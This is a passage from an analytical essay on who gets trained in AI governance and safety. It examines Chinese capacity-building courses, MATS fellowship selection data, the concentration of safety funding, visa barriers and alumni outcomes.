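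In China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026), Renan Gaya, who is responsible for data and AI at a Brazilian ministry, warns that AI may "create new forms of technological dependence" and says that countries must build their own capacity or at least depend less on others. Gaya thinks Chinese training and open-source models help with this. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, according to a Xinhua commentary on the news site Qianlong, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之四* (2026). Governments that joined and sent staff to the workshops presumably saw some benefit in doing so.

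Neither side's testimony is very good evidence. Gaya and Saleh were guests at Chinese workshops, and Chinese state or government outlets chose which of their remarks to publish. A guest who found the week useless was unlikely to say so to *China Daily*. Sinolytics sells advice about China to foreign businesses, and its argument is about the sponsor's motives. A sponsor with those motives can still run a good course.

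Recipient governments arguably have a choice of who trains them. People from Kenya and Rwanda attended the Shanghai course, and African countries also take British and Canadian aid. India sent officials to a course that China's internet regulator had helped write, built its own course for the public and brought in OpenAI. A government that learns from several rivals can compare what they teach, much as the humanities students Kuhn described compare authors who disagree. This works best for large countries with plenty of trained staff, since a small ministry with three people who understand AI may have to accept the course it can get.

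Choosing between sponsors also doesn't help much if they all teach people to use systems built elsewhere. Fudan Development Institute's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* describes a meeting where a speaker named Jiang warned that rich countries might keep control of the basic models, leaving developing countries to adapt them for local use. Carlos Correa, who directs the South Centre, a Geneva-based organization of developing countries, feared lasting dependence on outsiders for access to AI. Jiang had American companies in mind, but a country that depended on a Chinese model would be in much the same position. Open models ease the problem, but the country would still need foreign chips and, eventually, a newer model.

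The Dialogue's co-chairs similarly called for countries to gain the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as use it. Building that capacity costs far more than a week of lectures. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress.

Purchasing records could help show how far training serves the sponsor. When a course has more applicants than places, researchers could compare the ministries that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed, tracking which systems each bought over the next few years and whose technical standards they adopted. Comparing all participants with everybody else would be misleading, because a sponsor may invite its existing customers. Researchers would also need the contracts, because a ministry that buys from the sponsor on good terms, keeps its own data and can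 leave when it likes has probably learned something useful.

A quicker clue is whether the syllabus teaches trainees to compare suppliers. The health ministry with the chatbot would benefit from knowing what a competing product costs, who owns the patients' questions and how to get out of the contract. CGAIG's account of the Shanghai course lists a company-led session on business models for AI smartphones and another on market trends, but none on how to negotiate with those companies.

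## Whom research fellowships select: evidence from admissions data

Graduates may have agreed with what a program teaches before they applied. Admissions records could help show whether they did, but few programs publish them. The most detailed come from MATS, a mentored research fellowship. Its pilot had no open applications and took people nominated from the course that later became BlueDot Impact. Ryan Kidd, who was one of them and now runs MATS, describes this in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

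MATS divides its fellows into streams, each with one or more mentors and a research agenda. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, including researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, California, and meet with their mentor for at least an hour a week. About three-quarters then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so a mentor can direct a newcomer's work for a year or more.

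### The chain of trust

MATS calls its selection method a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisors, the advisors rate prospective mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects, with staff overseeing each step. This method lets MATS support research on subjects its own staff don't know well.

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. They wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to take 80. To find advisors who could review the applicants, staff listed about 100 people, invited about 30 and got 12. Staff wanted a range of perspectives, but only from within what they call the AI existential safety field. Most advisors named several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on evaluations of models, and five on governance, national security or information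 security. Three worked on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check, and three on cooperative AI, agent foundations or value alignment. No advisor named fairness, labor or access to AI, so an applicant who specialized in one of these would have had no expert reviewer.

The advisors scored each application out of ten, and the median application had four reviewers. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisors still had some biases.

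| Research track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| AI agency (theory of agents and how they interact) | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

MATS accepted 29% of interpretability researchers, the lowest rate of any track, compared with 61% of applicants in oversight and control. Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, so they don't seem to have simply favored their own subject. The preference for variety may explain the result, since one more mentor in a crowded field adds little. A single round of selection can evidently have a large effect on which research gets done, but all five tracks fit comfortably within the catastrophic-risk framing.

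At first, MATS kept its advisors' names private. A reader objected that totals by field gave outsiders too little information to audit the chain, and that publishing names would create accountability. MATS replied that it had promised the advisors confidentiality and that people give more honest ratings in private, as in anonymous peer review. The reader answered that anonymous review is recent in science and doesn't have a great track record, and suggested letting each advisor decide whether to go public. MATS later published 10 of the 12 names; the other two advisors asked to stay anonymous.

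The ten advisors include Neel Nanda, who also mentors a stream, and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, whom MATS lists as both a former fellow and a mentor. MATS ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, but when a former fellow helps choose the mentors who will choose the next fellows, a shared idea of good work can still circulate, much as DiMaggio and Powell expected in the professions. The advisors' names are public but their individual ratings are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a mentor with an unusual view of safety was judged fairly.

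### Three stages and a formula

Until recently, each MATS stream reviewed its own fellowship applicants. In summer 2026, MATS reviewed them centrally before the mentors saw them. The admissions figures come from an unsigned report, MATS (2026), dated May 10. MATS doesn't appear to have acknowledged the report publicly, but it is probably genuine. Someone called Sanyu helped label the data, and a MATS staff member of that name runs the application process. The 126 offers are also close to the 120 places MATS had announced, and the resulting 5.7% acceptance rate is within the 4–7% that MATS gives on its website.

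| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

These counts are from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. In stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks, and a language model screened out people who clearly fell short. In stage 2, a language model scored the applications against a rubric. Those who got through applied to particular streams in stage 3, and mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

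Most applicants chose the empirical track, where the stage 2 score was:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The relevance score was 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

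Suppose two applicants both get 8 out of 10 for research skills and 6 for everything else. The one with direct experience scores 4.0 + 2.1 + 0.9 = 7.0, while the one with distant experience scores 2.4 + 2.1 + 0.9 = 5.4. A 10 for technical execution would raise the second applicant's score only to 6.8.

The formula doesn't measure what applicants believe, but relevance depends on which streams exist, and those depend on the advisors and mentors. A good researcher who had spent five years studying bias in hiring software might well count as distant and so lose two-fifths of the marks for research skills. MATS tried other multipliers in *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* and found the current ones close to the best at predicting whom mentors would rank. That is a good reason to keep them if mentors choose well, but the test can't show whether they do, because it uses their choices as the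 standard.

Mentors could also overrule the score. Nanda runs a separate selection process, and 14 of his trainees failed stage 2. Streams still ranked eight of them, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. Streams ranked none of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed stage 2 and had no special route.

### Do fellows' priorities match the program's?

Another part of the application, which had applicants rank a set of AI risks, came closer to asking about conceptions of safety. MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides 2,199 applicants into fifths by this score. The last two columns below are calculated from the published ones. For example, 15.1% of 423 applicants is 64 people.

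| Score | Applicants | Mean score | Ranked by a stream | People ranked | Share of all ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 | 9% |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 | 12% |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 | 20% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 | 25% |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 | 34% |

The highest-scoring fifth made up 19% of applicants but 34% of those whom mentors ranked. The mean score was about 69 among all applicants and about 77 among those ranked, assuming the ranked applicants in each fifth had scores typical of that fifth.

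MATS summarizes the association with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. MATS found an AUC of 0.646, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.607 to 0.688.

The table gives almost the same result. Pairing each of its 188 ranked people with each of its 2,011 unranked people makes 378,068 pairs. The ranked person is in a higher fifth in 54.4% of these pairs, and both people are in the same fifth in 19.5%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.64.

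This selection effect is moderate. In the invented fellowship with 1,000 applicants, selection multiplied the odds of holding view V by four. At MATS, streams ranked 15.1% of the highest fifth and 7.0% of everyone else, so selection multiplied the odds of being in the highest fifth by about 2.2.

What the score measures is less clear, because the report doesn't include the reference ordering or the list of risks. A low scorer might have ranked discrimination first, if that was on the list, or might have ranked engineered pandemics above loss of control. MATS would be selecting for the catastrophic-risk framing if it rejected the first applicant, but only for one opinion within that framing if it rejected the second.

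The score may also reflect knowledge or skill. Someone who has read a lot of safety research is more likely to know the expected order, and may also be a better researcher. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports whether several other signals, including engagement with AI safety, improved on the skills score at predicting mentors' choices. None made a dramatic difference. MATS has the data for a more direct test, which would compare applicants who had the same skills score but ordered the risks differently.

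Finalists provide a partial test of whether the score is only a stand-in for skill, because most of them had passed the same skills threshold, although they still differed in skill. Among 791 finalists on the empirical track, the AUC was 0.612, with a confidence interval from 0.562 to 0.661. The association persisted, which counts a little against the idea that the score only reflects skill. MATS concludes that most of the effect came from earlier stages, where low scorers dropped out more often. That may be true, but the finalists' confidence interval overlaps heavily with the one for all applicants, so the association could be just as strong among finalists. MATS doesn't state whether the language model or the mentors used the risk ranking. If they did, part of the association is there by design.

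Contacts in the field also predicted mentors' choices, though probably less well than the risk score did. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of the rest. MATS describes having such a referee as the easiest indicator to collect of whether someone is in the field. Part of the gap may reflect referees vouching for excellent work rather than favoritism. Among finalists on the empirical track, having such a referee had an AUC of 0.568, compared with 0.612 for the risk score. The number of types of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in barely predicted mentors' choices, with an AUC of 0.525 among all applicants.

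Some of what looks like selection at MATS could be training that happened elsewhere. MATS tells applicants that they should already know the main accounts of AI risk and directs them to BlueDot's resources, among others. A person who learned the expected ordering from BlueDot and then got into MATS would count as evidence of selection in the MATS data, even though a course had changed their mind. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that 15.2% of returning applicants were ranked in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of new ones. Some returning applicants may have taken such a course between attempts, though persistence and extra research experience would help too.

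The data also start too late to capture self-selection, because people who think catastrophic risk is a distraction probably don't apply to MATS. The applicants' mean score of 69 might show that they already largely agreed with the program, but that is hard to judge without knowing what a random ordering would score.

### Should a fellowship screen for motivation?

MATS describes reducing catastrophic risk as its only goal and says it wants people committed to that rather than to a general career in AI. It says the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment". In an internal memo that MATS cites, Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to safety.

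There is a good case for selecting fellows who care about AI's risks. In summer 2026, donors paid for each MATS fellow's $15,000 stipend, $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. The skills that fellows learn are also useful for making AI more powerful, and companies pay very well for them. A fellow who doesn't care about the risks has little reason to turn down a job at one of these companies, and MATS can't make anyone stay in safety research. Motivation also affects the quality of the work, because fellows eventually choose their own projects, and someone who understands why a danger matters is more likely to notice when an experiment is no longer relevant to it.

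People can do useful safety work for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. An engineer who enjoys building reliable software but has no firm opinion about extinction could make a tool that saves a whole research team time. A field that admits mainly people who agree with it also has fewer members likely to spot its mistakes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint about gatekeeping applies too, because a researcher could care a great deal about reducing harm from AI and still fail a test of commitment to preventing catastrophe.

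MATS seems to require less knowledge of AI safety than its advice to applicants suggests. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS doesn't currently put much emphasis on broad knowledge of the field when selecting fellows, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it. He thought this might be a weakness if MATS didn't help fellows acquire it. Requirements vary by stream. An applicant who doesn't know what deceptive alignment is (when an AI behaves well in training while hiding other goals) could struggle to be selected by a mentor who works on controlling such systems, but perhaps not by one who works on interpretability.

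Nobody has shown that screening for motivation leads to better research. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares earlier cohorts' applications with their mentors' later ratings. Information available at the application stage explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. (The commentary gives the figure as under 25%, which its own table contradicts.) The ratings are also a poor test of whether motivation improves research, because they average four marks, for domain skill, research execution, safety knowledge and mission alignment, so a fellow who shares the mentor's views gets credit for that directly. The four marks also tend to rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors who like a fellow's experiments rate the fellow's motives more highly. A fairer test would have outside researchers assess the fellows' work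 a few years later, without knowing how the fellows had answered the risk question.

A fellowship with a narrow purpose can reasonably ask applicants about their motivation, but asking them to rank risks is a weak way to assess it. Two equally committed people can disagree about which danger is greatest, and an ambitious applicant who cares about neither danger can look up the expected answer. MATS recommended continuing to use the score but not trusting it blindly. MATS's instructions for its latest application describe written answers and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, but don't mention a risk ranking, so MATS may have dropped it.

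### Who applies

Completed applications rose from 878 in the seventh cohort to about 2,200 in the tenth (summer 2026). Over the same period, women's share of the applicants who gave their gender rose from 24% to 31%, according to MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*. Women were more likely than men to get an offer or a place on the waiting list in two of the four cohorts and less likely in the other two, and none of the gaps was large enough to rule out chance. The change therefore came from who applied rather than from mentors' preferences. Race is harder to assess because the groups are small and many applicants in the ninth cohort left the question blank.

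MATS writes in *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* that applicants are becoming less formally qualified, but in its table the share with doctorates rose for most of the period, from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth. The share then appears to drop to 8% in the tenth, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the figure is unreliable. Kidd put the median fellow's age at 27 and said that about 15% of fellows already had a PhD.

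According to MATS, about half of its fellows are international. This is weak evidence of how many come from the Global South, since a Canadian and a Kenyan would both count as international. Even if MATS recruited equally from every continent, it could still admit mainly people who agree about which risks to prioritize.

### Different entry requirements

MATS has shifted towards seeking applicants whose backgrounds fit the security framing. For autumn 2026, it added a biosecurity track and particularly encouraged applications from policy professionals who had worked on national security, cybersecurity, US–China relations, biosecurity or nuclear policy. Someone from any of these fields would fit in at Britain's AI Security Institute. The list doesn't include discrimination law, labor or international development.

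Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship, which has an ethics framing, evidently looks for established figures rather than newcomers. A 24-year-old programmer with no public record would probably have little chance there, while the strategist from the domestic workers' alliance would probably get a low score for technical execution at MATS. Requirements like these can keep the programs' framings distinct even if nobody asks applicants what they believe, because young programmers and labor organizers are likely to arrive with different worries about AI. Oxford names its fellows but doesn't seem to publish anything about the people it didn't choose, so the effect of its selection can only be guessed at.

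## Funding, location and jobs: evidence from program records

A safety fellowship costs far more than most participants could pay. MATS pays its fellows and BlueDot's courses are free, so both depend on donors. Grant databases show that there are few such donors.

### Who pays for the fellowships

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of the $7 billion it has given away across all causes came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

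The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, lists some of these grants in *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*. Others appear in Open Philanthropy's records, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* has a copy of the entry for ARENA. The grants below date from about 2025.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | General support | $25,650,000 |
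| FAR.AI | Field-building | $6,650,000 |
| ERA | AI fellowships | $2,344,000 |
| MATS | Research expenses for one cohort | $2,322,000 |
| PIBBSS | Summer fellowship | $1,686,000 |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | General support | $1,647,000 |
| ARENA | Bootcamp | $1,037,000 |
| ML4Good | Bootcamps | $955,000 |
| Training for Good | Operating costs and an EU policy fellowship | $461,000 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Summer fellowship | $350,000 |
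| University of Chicago | Existential risk fellowship | $245,000 |
| AI Safety Argentina | Research scholarships | $77,000 |

Some of these programs have other donors. In 2024, MATS thanked the Foresight Institute, donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund, and grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The shares below are calculated from its figures and exclude two small funds with an estimate for only one year.

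| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 74% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 6% | $100M | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Four smaller funders | $16M | 3% | $50M | 3% |

A common way to measure funding concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide one by the total. The result is the number of funders giving equal amounts that would produce the same concentration. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026.

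The estimates are rough. They count some money twice because funders also give to one another and Longview mostly directs other people's donations. Coefficient's own lower figure for 2025 would change its share only slightly, to 71%. The bulletin covers only philanthropy, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Funding is becoming less concentrated, but several of the new donors got their money from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Before Anthropic's IPO, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Chen (2026),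 in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have a lot invested in AI.

A fellowship with five donors could therefore lose all five in one crash. Someone Chen consulted suggested this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable then. That is plausible if AI has stopped improving, but a price war or a lawsuit could also make share prices collapse while the models keep improving.

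### Coefficient's case for capacity building

Like governments, Coefficient uses the term "capacity building" for training and recruitment. It argues that a researcher who spends a week persuading an equally talented friend to join the field may gain it a whole career of work, which is worth much more than a week of research. The argument depends on whether the friend can be persuaded and what the friend would otherwise have done. If there was already a 50% chance that the friend would join, the expected gain is half as large.

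Coefficient's evidence that people can be persuaded comes partly from a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents were asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without any suggested answers. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that Coefficient's capacity-building team was funding. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. Only 2% named MATS, and 2% named the online course that became BlueDot's, but the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when both were small.

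Coefficient found some respondents through organizations that do this kind of work, and its own name on the survey may have reminded people of its grantees. A bigger problem is that it surveyed people already in or close to the field. Someone who joined the same university group as a respondent but then went into banking wouldn't have been asked. Many respondents had clearly taken part in Coefficient-funded programs on their way into the field, as one would expect when it funds so many of them. The survey can't show how many would have entered the field without those programs.

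Coefficient also argues that money is worth more now than later. It thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years, and organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use a larger budget well. It has therefore sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. If the foundation is right about the timing, a slower process could waste some of the most useful years. But the faster process leaves fewer people to ask whether a proposal rests on assumptions that only the field's insiders share.

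### Company and government money

AI companies pay for some fellowships directly. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs. The fellowship is partly a long trial for future employees. Between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time job offer from the company, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

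USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort that starts in January 2027: AI safety, AI security, economics and policy, machine-learning performance, and reinforcement learning. The last two involve skills that are also used to make models more capable, so not everyone who has been an Anthropic Fellow should be counted as a safety researcher.

Governments fund little training of this sort. They train their own and other countries' officials, and Britain's Alignment Project funds research projects rather than fellowship places. American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

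### Grants outside the United States and Britain

AI Safety Argentina's $77,000 is the only grant in the table to a group in the Global South. The London Initiative for Safe AI, which provides office space for researchers, received 21 times as much. Other grants outside the two main countries included Open Philanthropy's support for Training for Good's fellowship in EU technology policy and $327,000 from Good Ventures to Epistea, a Czech organization, for a conference.

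Coefficient has made more than 2,600 grants, so a few lists are too small a sample to show what share goes abroad. Distance doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the same Open Philanthropy list includes $1.7 million for a farm-animal charity in Turkey and $650,000 for one in Taiwan. The more likely obstacle is that few AI safety groups in poorer countries are large enough to ask for much, though small grants also help to keep them small. BlueDot's grant complicates the comparison because BlueDot's online courses reach people in countries where Coefficient funds no local group.

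### Getting from Nairobi to Berkeley

Most of the large research fellowships expect people to work in person, usually in Berkeley or London.

| Program | Where | Pay | Visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | Berkeley or London, remote in some cases | $1,600 a week, plus housing and travel | J-1 visa for Berkeley, no visa support for London |
| Anthropic Fellows | Berkeley or London, with a remote option | $3,850 a week | No sponsorship |
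| ARENA | London | Travel, accommodation and meals | Organizers pay the costs |

Suppose MATS offers a place to a software engineer in Nairobi who has a Kenyan passport. MATS pays for the flight and housing, and $19,200 over 12 weeks should make up for the lost salary, so money isn't the main difficulty. The engineer would have between nine and eleven weeks to get a visa, because offers go out in early to mid-November and the program starts on January 19, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

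To attend the program in Berkeley, the engineer needs a J-1, the American visa for exchange visitors. MATS arranges the sponsorship. The engineer then pays a registration fee and an application fee, which Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that hosts scholars on the same visa, lists as $180 and about $190, and interviews at the US embassy. The lab allows a month for its own paperwork and warns that the visa can take from a week to several months. If MATS also needs a month, the embassy has five to seven weeks to issue the visa before the engineer starts missing the program.

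An American with the same offer wouldn't need a visa. If the engineer's visa is late, the engineer can ask to start late or work remotely. Remote work depends mainly on the mentor, and Nairobi is eleven hours ahead of Berkeley in January. MATS also suggests its London office to people who can't get an American visa, but it offers no visa support there, and a Kenyan would need permission from the British government.

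Anthropic's fellowship would be closed to this engineer because it requires fellows to have, or get for themselves, authorization to work full time in the United States, Britain or Canada. This requirement seems to apply to remote fellows too.

MATS's visa arrangements favored richer countries more openly before the J-1 gave everyone from abroad the same route into Berkeley. For its summer 2025 program, MATS told foreign fellows to apply for a business visitor visa, or for an electronic travel authorization if their country qualified. The authorization took three days and was available to Germans, for example, but not to Kenyans. MATS warned that the business visa could take much longer, depending on the applicant's country.

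These rules make it harder for people from poorer countries to take part, though none of the rules concerns beliefs about AI. Someone who has watched a ministry struggle to get a working system is probably more likely than a Californian to see exclusion from AI as a danger.

### What alumni do next

In its recruitment announcement for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows. It said about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. The announcement doesn't say how many alumni these percentages are based on.

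In an earlier survey, from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all. If none of the people who didn't reply were working in the field, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey from it. "Independent research" also covers very different situations, from a two-year grant to a gap between jobs.

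MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The report gives no response rate, but it was about 28% if the survey went to all 446 fellows MATS counted a few months later. MATS acknowledges that people who volunteer to answer tend to be engaged and successful.

Alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 respondents), followed by a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and individual support from staff (13). In its commentary, MATS claims that connections and resumes dominate the list and that skills come up less often, but skills rank first in its own table. The claim would be more defensible if MATS had grouped the answers, because a resume, connections and a reference all make a person easier to hire, and together they received 75 mentions.

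The survey's figures on employers are harder to use. It lists all 18 respondents in the most recent cohort as working at a leading AI company and 94% as working at an AI safety organization. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the coding is wrong.

For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay compiled the public profiles of 647 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, so the count doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. Eighty had done another one before and 72 another one after, so 13 had done both. The share was highest at IAPS, where Clay counted only 12 people, and at the Talos Network, where it was 32% of 62. Clay thinks it doesn't look very efficient for so many to go on to another fellowship. Some of them may be moving sensibly from technical work to policy, while others may be waiting for a job.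 Adding up the places on every fellowship therefore overstates the number of people trained.

BlueDot also advertises that its graduates work at AI companies and in government, but a list of employers doesn't show what share of participants went on to safety jobs. The course has had more than 10,000 participants, so even if it had placed 500 people in such jobs, that would be less than 5%. This wouldn't be a bad result for a short free course, since many people take it without wanting a new career.

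Even perfect records wouldn't show how much a program contributed, because people who can get through MATS's selection would often have done well without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which means many were already strongly committed when they arrived. When asked about their publications, 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

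The waiting list offers a better comparison. MATS could follow up after two years with the 63 people on its summer 2026 list and compare what they are doing with what the lowest-ranked fellows it accepted are doing. Some of the waitlisted people will have gone to another fellowship, so the difference would show what MATS adds compared with the next best option, rather than with no training. MATS could also ask both groups which harms from AI worry them most, which job records don't show.

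### Whether funders, cities and employers narrow the field

Transformer, which covers AI policy and gets most of its funding from Coefficient, argues that AI safety has become too insular. Many safety researchers, their donors and their friends at AI companies work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some live together. In such a small circle, people can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can dominate.

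One example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it misguided and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. The grantmakers' influence has limits, though, since interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate when MATS chose its mentors.

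Employers can narrow what researchers study without changing their beliefs. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A graduate who joins such a company may keep the beliefs they learned in a fellowship but avoid research that those beliefs would otherwise lead them to do.

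Defenders of the field point out that most academics long regarded alignment as a fringe subject, and that donors from effective altruism paid for it when hardly anyone else would. Without those donors, MATS might not exist. But this history explains the concentration of funding ten years ago better than it explains today's. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

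They also point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. This is a good argument for posting results online before peer review, but a less convincing one for having the same people fund, mentor and hire one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that someone he already knows is much easier to take on than a stranger he has to vet. Choosing people he knows saves him time, but it favors those who already live nearby over people like the engineer in Nairobi.

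Some also complain that the programs train too many researchers. Kairos and Constellation, which expect far more research fellows than other fellows in 2026, report that advertisements for research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants. They say jobs in management or operations may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five meet the main requirements. The two organizations have an interest in this problem because they run a residency that trains people for management and operations jobs.

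The requirements include a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, so part of the shortage is a shortage of managers who already share the field's outlook. Someone who has run a large hospital department might not qualify. The usual defence of these requirements is that program managers in small organizations make strategic decisions every week and will make bad ones if they don't understand the field's priorities. That defence depends on how fast an outsider can learn those priorities. Some people in the field think it takes months, while a manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects thinks two or three weeks is enough. An organization could test this by hiring a few experienced outsiders and comparing their decisions with those of insiders after six months.

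Programs have started to respond. MATS now has seven tracks, including policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and one for founders and field-builders. These give people who don't want to be machine-learning researchers a way in, but they mostly offer new ways to work on catastrophic and security risks. A track on discrimination, or on countries that can't get AI at all, would be a bigger change. Because more than half of the expected money comes from one foundation, such a track would probably need that foundation's support or a new donor. The OpenAI Foundation could be that donor, since it funds work on AI's economic impact and its effects on young people. However, a fellowship that accepted its money would be studying the economic effects of its donor's main asset.

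## Accounts from participants, local organizers and outside observers

Career records show where people went after a fellowship, but not why they joined or whether they felt they belonged. First-hand accounts can help answer those questions, but most come from people with a stake in the answers, and critics wrote the best-known study of AI safety as a community.

### Ahmed's study of the field

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who had worked mainly on technology in China, had been meeting people who worried about superintelligence since graduate school in Berkeley. They seemed close-knit and a little outside the mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started giving such people large sums through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that this funding prompted the study. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton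 wanted to know what a small, well-connected group would do with so much money. FTX soon went bankrupt and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, argues that several overlapping groups have merged into a single epistemic community. The groups came together around an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. According to the paper, the community sustains itself at four sites.

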